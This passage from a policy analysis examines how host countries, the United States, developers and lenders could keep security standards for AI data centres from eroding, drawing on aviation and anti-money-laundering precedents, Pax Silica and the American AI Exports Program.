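Aviation offers a close precedent, one that several of the countries now bidding for data centres have experienced. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits governments' oversight of their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether governments meet those standards. If a government falls short, its country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States.

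| Country | FAA rating below the standard |
|---|---|
| India | January 2014 to April 2015 |
| Malaysia | 2019 to 2022 |
| Indonesia | 2007 to 2016 |
| Thailand | 2015 to 2025 |

All four governments regained the higher rating, though some took far longer than others. The penalty is mild because airlines can keep their existing flights. A similar rule for data centres could block the supply of new chips but let operators keep using their old ones. It would affect them within a few years, as their hardware aged.

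In finance, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering. Experts from other countries evaluate each government, and the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The UAE was on the list from March 2022 until February 2024, and left it after strengthening its enforcement. A government that wants foreign capital has a strong reason to avoid being listed, even though no court can compel it to change its laws.

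Certification would be harder in AI than in aviation, where inspectors can draw on decades of accident reports. AI specialists still disagree about which measures would keep state hackers away from model weights. Refusing imports would also be difficult. A developer knows where it trained its model and could be fined for lying about it, but nobody can easily establish whether an engineer used an AI system from an uncertified country to design a car.

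The proposal also covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence partly because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Certifiers would have the same problem at a data centre that serves both military and civilian customers.

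When a whole country receives a single grade, a careful operator suffers for its government's failings. This is partly intended, because the operator will then press the government to improve. But a country that builds its inspection service slowly could lose investment for years, as Thailand's nine years below the aviation standard suggest. As a compromise, individual sites in a country without a certificate could qualify through an independent audit.

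Governments have not created the organisation Trager and colleagues proposed. The United States has little reason to share a power it can now use alone, unless it needs other suppliers' cooperation. Host countries would gain more, because a published test would replace decisions that can change with each trade negotiation.

### Agreements among hosts

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant power "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He urged middle powers to form coalitions issue by issue. Host states could apply his idea by promising one another not to drop a particular standard to win a data centre.

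Such a pact is easier to keep if its members bid against each other often. In the two-host example, a host that breaks the pact gets 80 instead of 50, an immediate gain of 30. If its rival then lowers its own standard for good, each later contest is worth 40 instead of 50. With a contest every year and a discount rate of 6 percent, the later losses add up to about 167 in today's terms, far more than the gain. With a contest every five years and ministers who discount the future at 10 percent a year, the losses come to only about 16, which is less than the gain. A pact is therefore harder to keep when hosts compete for a few very large projects than when they compete for a steady flow of smaller ones.

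If nearly all of the harm falls abroad, the pact fails even with a contest every year. If the winner bears a harm of only 2, for example, a state that breaks the pact gains 48 at once and loses about 1 in each later contest, or roughly 17 in total. Hosts might agree to protect water supplies or household electricity bills, because they would bear most of the damage themselves, but they have little reason to restrain one another over chips that end up in China.

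The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has only voluntary AI rules. It published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024, and its leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network. ASEAN governments decide by consensus, so the country with the most to lose can block a binding rule or stay out of it. In 2002, for example, they signed an agreement on smoke from forest fires, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

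The November 2026 chip rule gives some of these governments a reason to act together. Four of the five countries under its new destination test belong to ASEAN, whose members already exchange customs documents electronically through the ASEAN Single Window. If they added AI servers to that exchange, an official could see that a shipment had left Singapore for Malaysia and never arrived, or had arrived and left again under another description. The four could offer Washington this tracking and, in return, ask BIS to exempt local companies with good records. The public comment period is still open, but Malaysia and Singapore have so far responded separately.

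The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have had a customs union since 2003, so a common permit for moving AI chips would be practical. The rivalry between Saudi Arabia and the UAE is a larger obstacle. Since 2024, Saudi government agencies have generally refused contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, which puts pressure on companies based in Dubai. The UAE also has better access to chips than Saudi Arabia, so it has little reason to bargain jointly with it. Washington could split the Southeast Asian governments in the same way by exempting one of them.

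Even a broad coalition of hosts would have limited bargaining power. Countries outside the United States and China together received only about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending, and that scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars are unlikely to change much. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where legal control, security and reliability matter more than cost. Strict standards would help sell such services, because a hospital or bank may pay extra for a site that passes an inspection, even if a developer looking for the cheapest place to train a model may not.

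Hosts could also sign bilateral agreements. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a common framework for "digital embassies", a version of the data embassies described earlier. Such an agreement could guarantee inspections at a few sites, but it would not restrain rival bidders.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

Washington has built its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other AI inputs. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. India signed in February, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Union signed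 in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, one more than ITIF. The group includes rival hosts and the United States, which licenses chip exports to them, so it is a natural place to negotiate security standards.

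The members of Pax Silica have not so far used it to hold standards up. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, and they say they want to build "trusted information networks", including data centres. But the declaration itself does not define "trusted", appoint an inspector or set any penalty, even for a government that allows chips to be diverted.

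Singapore's experience suggests that membership brings little protection either. Eleven months after Singapore helped found the group, BIS put Singapore on the list of countries where non-American companies need a licence for advanced chips. Other governments therefore have less reason to expect a reward for joining.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate statement from June 2026, may even push standards down. Its signatories, 35 by ITIF's count, aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The wording is looser, because the signatories also want AI to be "secure and trusted" and nothing stops them from passing a strict law. Still, an official who opposes a new reporting duty could now cite an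 international statement in support.

Bean reports that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that Canada and Mexico are not members. Bean still prefers it to the alternatives. Its large membership could become useful if member governments added even a modest duty, such as telling one another when a shipment of AI chips goes missing.

The American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls the American SI Exports Program, works through companies instead. The US government promotes packages of American technology to foreign buyers, and each package must cover hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026), and in November the Commerce Department chose a first group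 of 33 consortia. A second phase opened to applications on 30 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). In that phase, companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full package.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) bars consortia from including members, subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", or companies those countries control. Applicants must describe their security measures, their compliance with export controls and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will follow. The Commerce Department weighs this information with other factors, without a fixed scoring formula.

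The call therefore asks for a security plan but sets no minimum level of protection for model weights. CNAS (2025) had recommended building the programme on effective national security standards, and the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also recommends rigorous and consistent security rules for exports. The two groups' agreement suggests that stronger terms would have some political support.

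Commerce could require more security in return for selecting a package, since selection can bring a faster licence review, though not a guaranteed licence. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt site three months sooner is worth about $178 million. Spending $10 million a year on extra guards and checks would lower the site's value by about $124 million. Roughly $84 million of that is the discounted cost over the model's twelve years, and the other $40 million is the reduction in the business's estimated value afterwards. If the faster review saved three months, the company would still be better off after paying for those measures.

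Whether the AI exports programme can hold standards up depends largely on whether companies need its help, because a company that would have made the sale without it can ignore conditions it dislikes. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not merely to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

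Host governments can choose from the packages but have no vote on the security terms. The lead company must be American, and American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Foreign companies can join, but a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases and only in its home country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* adds that Commerce's March guidance did not explain how the programme would work with Pax Silica, in which host governments are at least represented.

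### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a "democratic compute coalition", a loose network of allies that would build data centres together and agree on some rules for AI. It would have no formal organisation, and members would not have to agree on every issue. The rules could include common duties to report incidents, and each country could accept the others' safety tests. Members could also get better access to chips, and losing that access is the plan's only clear penalty for leaving.

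A network of government AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has already run joint tests of AI models and agents, though Singapore was the only founding member among the main bidders for data centres. If the network's members came to trust one another's results, a developer could pass a test once instead of in every country, and a host would gain little by offering to waive the test. But the institutes test only AI systems, so their work does not show whether a data centre's chips are protected.

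More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, but its commitments were voluntary and set no security standard for data centres.

The case for limiting the coalition to democracies rests partly on safety. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, and cite Chernobyl. A free press and independent courts do make it easier to discover that an inspection never took place. But checking that a state is a democracy is a poor substitute for checking its security. A coalition of democracies would admit India, which has no standard for protecting model weights, and exclude Vietnam, a one-party state that is the only one of the eight main Asian and Gulf bidders with a general AI law in force.

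Excluding the Gulf would also carry risks. The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model when war risks are left out, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the United States should work with the Gulf states while avoiding too much dependence on them. If the Gulf states could get chips on easier terms outside the coalition, they might become lax rivals to its members. It would be safer to apply the same security conditions to every country that receives the chips and reserve the political cooperation for democracies.

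### Rules that companies carry with them

A developer can require the same protection for its model weights at every site, whatever the local law. If it does, a host cannot win the project by offering weaker security, so p in the two-host example falls to zero for that rule. The host government does not have to join an agreement, because the developer enforces the rule by ending its contract with any site operator that breaks it.

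At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including G42, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publicly promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The promises were voluntary, and the companies did not agree on an outside inspector. A contract with a right of audit, like the one Microsoft obtained from G42, is stronger because the customer can check what the operator does and leave if the operator doesn't comply.

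Companies have weaker reasons to check who rents their chips, because they earn as much from an unsuitable customer as from any other. The US government can make such checks a condition of supply. BIS's January 2026 rules for selling certain chips to China require the seller to list remote users with ties to China, Iran, Russia and several other countries. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory tests only how powerful the chips are, but BIS could also require independent audits of the buyer's security.

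One operator's checks can still miss how much a customer rents elsewhere. The November rule lets each data centre rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 300 GB200 chips without a licence. A company renting from twenty unconnected sites could therefore use the equivalent of about 6,000 chips, enough for a substantial business running trained models, while each operator saw only a small customer. A confidential register of large rentals would reveal the total. A regulator or an independent body would have to hold it, because competing cloud companies are unlikely to show one another their customer lists.

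Lenders could write similar conditions into their loans. Since 2003 many banks have followed the Equator Principles, which tie finance for large projects to environmental and social checks. The borrower agrees to conditions in the loan agreement, and the bank can act if the borrower breaks them. No comparable principles seem to exist for the security of AI data centres.

Lenders would have to offer a fairly large discount for good security to change an operator's behaviour. On a $3 billion loan, they would have to cut the interest rate by a third of a percentage point to cover $10 million a year of extra security. Refusing to lend without an audit would have more effect, because a project that cannot raise money opens late or not at all. Insurers could likewise refuse to cover chip theft at a site that does not keep count of its chips.

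Lenders mostly care about repayment, so they have little direct interest in whether chips help a Chinese developer. American penalties give them a reason to care, because an operator that BIS bars from buying chips cannot replace its hardware and may default on its loan. But this motive depends on whether lenders expect BIS to impose those penalties, and a site that a wealthy government or a hyperscaler pays for itself may have no lender.

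### Which agreement suits which standard

| Standard | Most suitable agreement | Who could check | What a defector would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the diversion of chips | Chip licences negotiated with hosts | BIS and local customs, using shared records | The next chips |
| Knowing who rents chips | The same licence conditions in every country | Operators, with a regulator holding the register | Chips, and perhaps loans |
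| Protecting model weights | Developers' contracts based on a common standard | Independent auditors | The developer's business |
| Testing models and reporting incidents | Laws in large markets, with shared tests | Regulators and safety institutes | Access to those markets |
| Maintaining competent inspectors | Certification of countries | Experts from other governments | New chips or foreign customers |
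| Limiting the use of water and power | National law, or a pact among neighbours | Local regulators | The neighbours' restraint |

Chip licences are best suited to preventing diversion, because the host bears little of the harm and so has little reason to prevent it on its own. They are less suited to shaping general safety law. If Washington made chip licences conditional on a host's rules for testing models, it would be taking a side in that country's politics, and the present administration might well ask for lighter rules. Large markets such as the European Union can set testing standards without controlling the supply of chips.

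Model weights are different because the developer already wants to protect them, but it lacks a common way to compare a site in Johor with one in Abu Dhabi. A shared audit standard would fill that gap at modest cost.

Certification would take longest, since governments would have to create an organisation and train inspectors. They could start with an agreement among the countries that supply the industry. The United States designs most of the leading chips, but Taiwan and South Korea also have advanced chip factories, and Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment those factories use. If these governments agreed on the conditions for supplying a host, the United States would find it harder to trade those conditions away on its own. Decisions would be slower, though, and a host that wanted chips quickly would have more reason to look for them on the black market.
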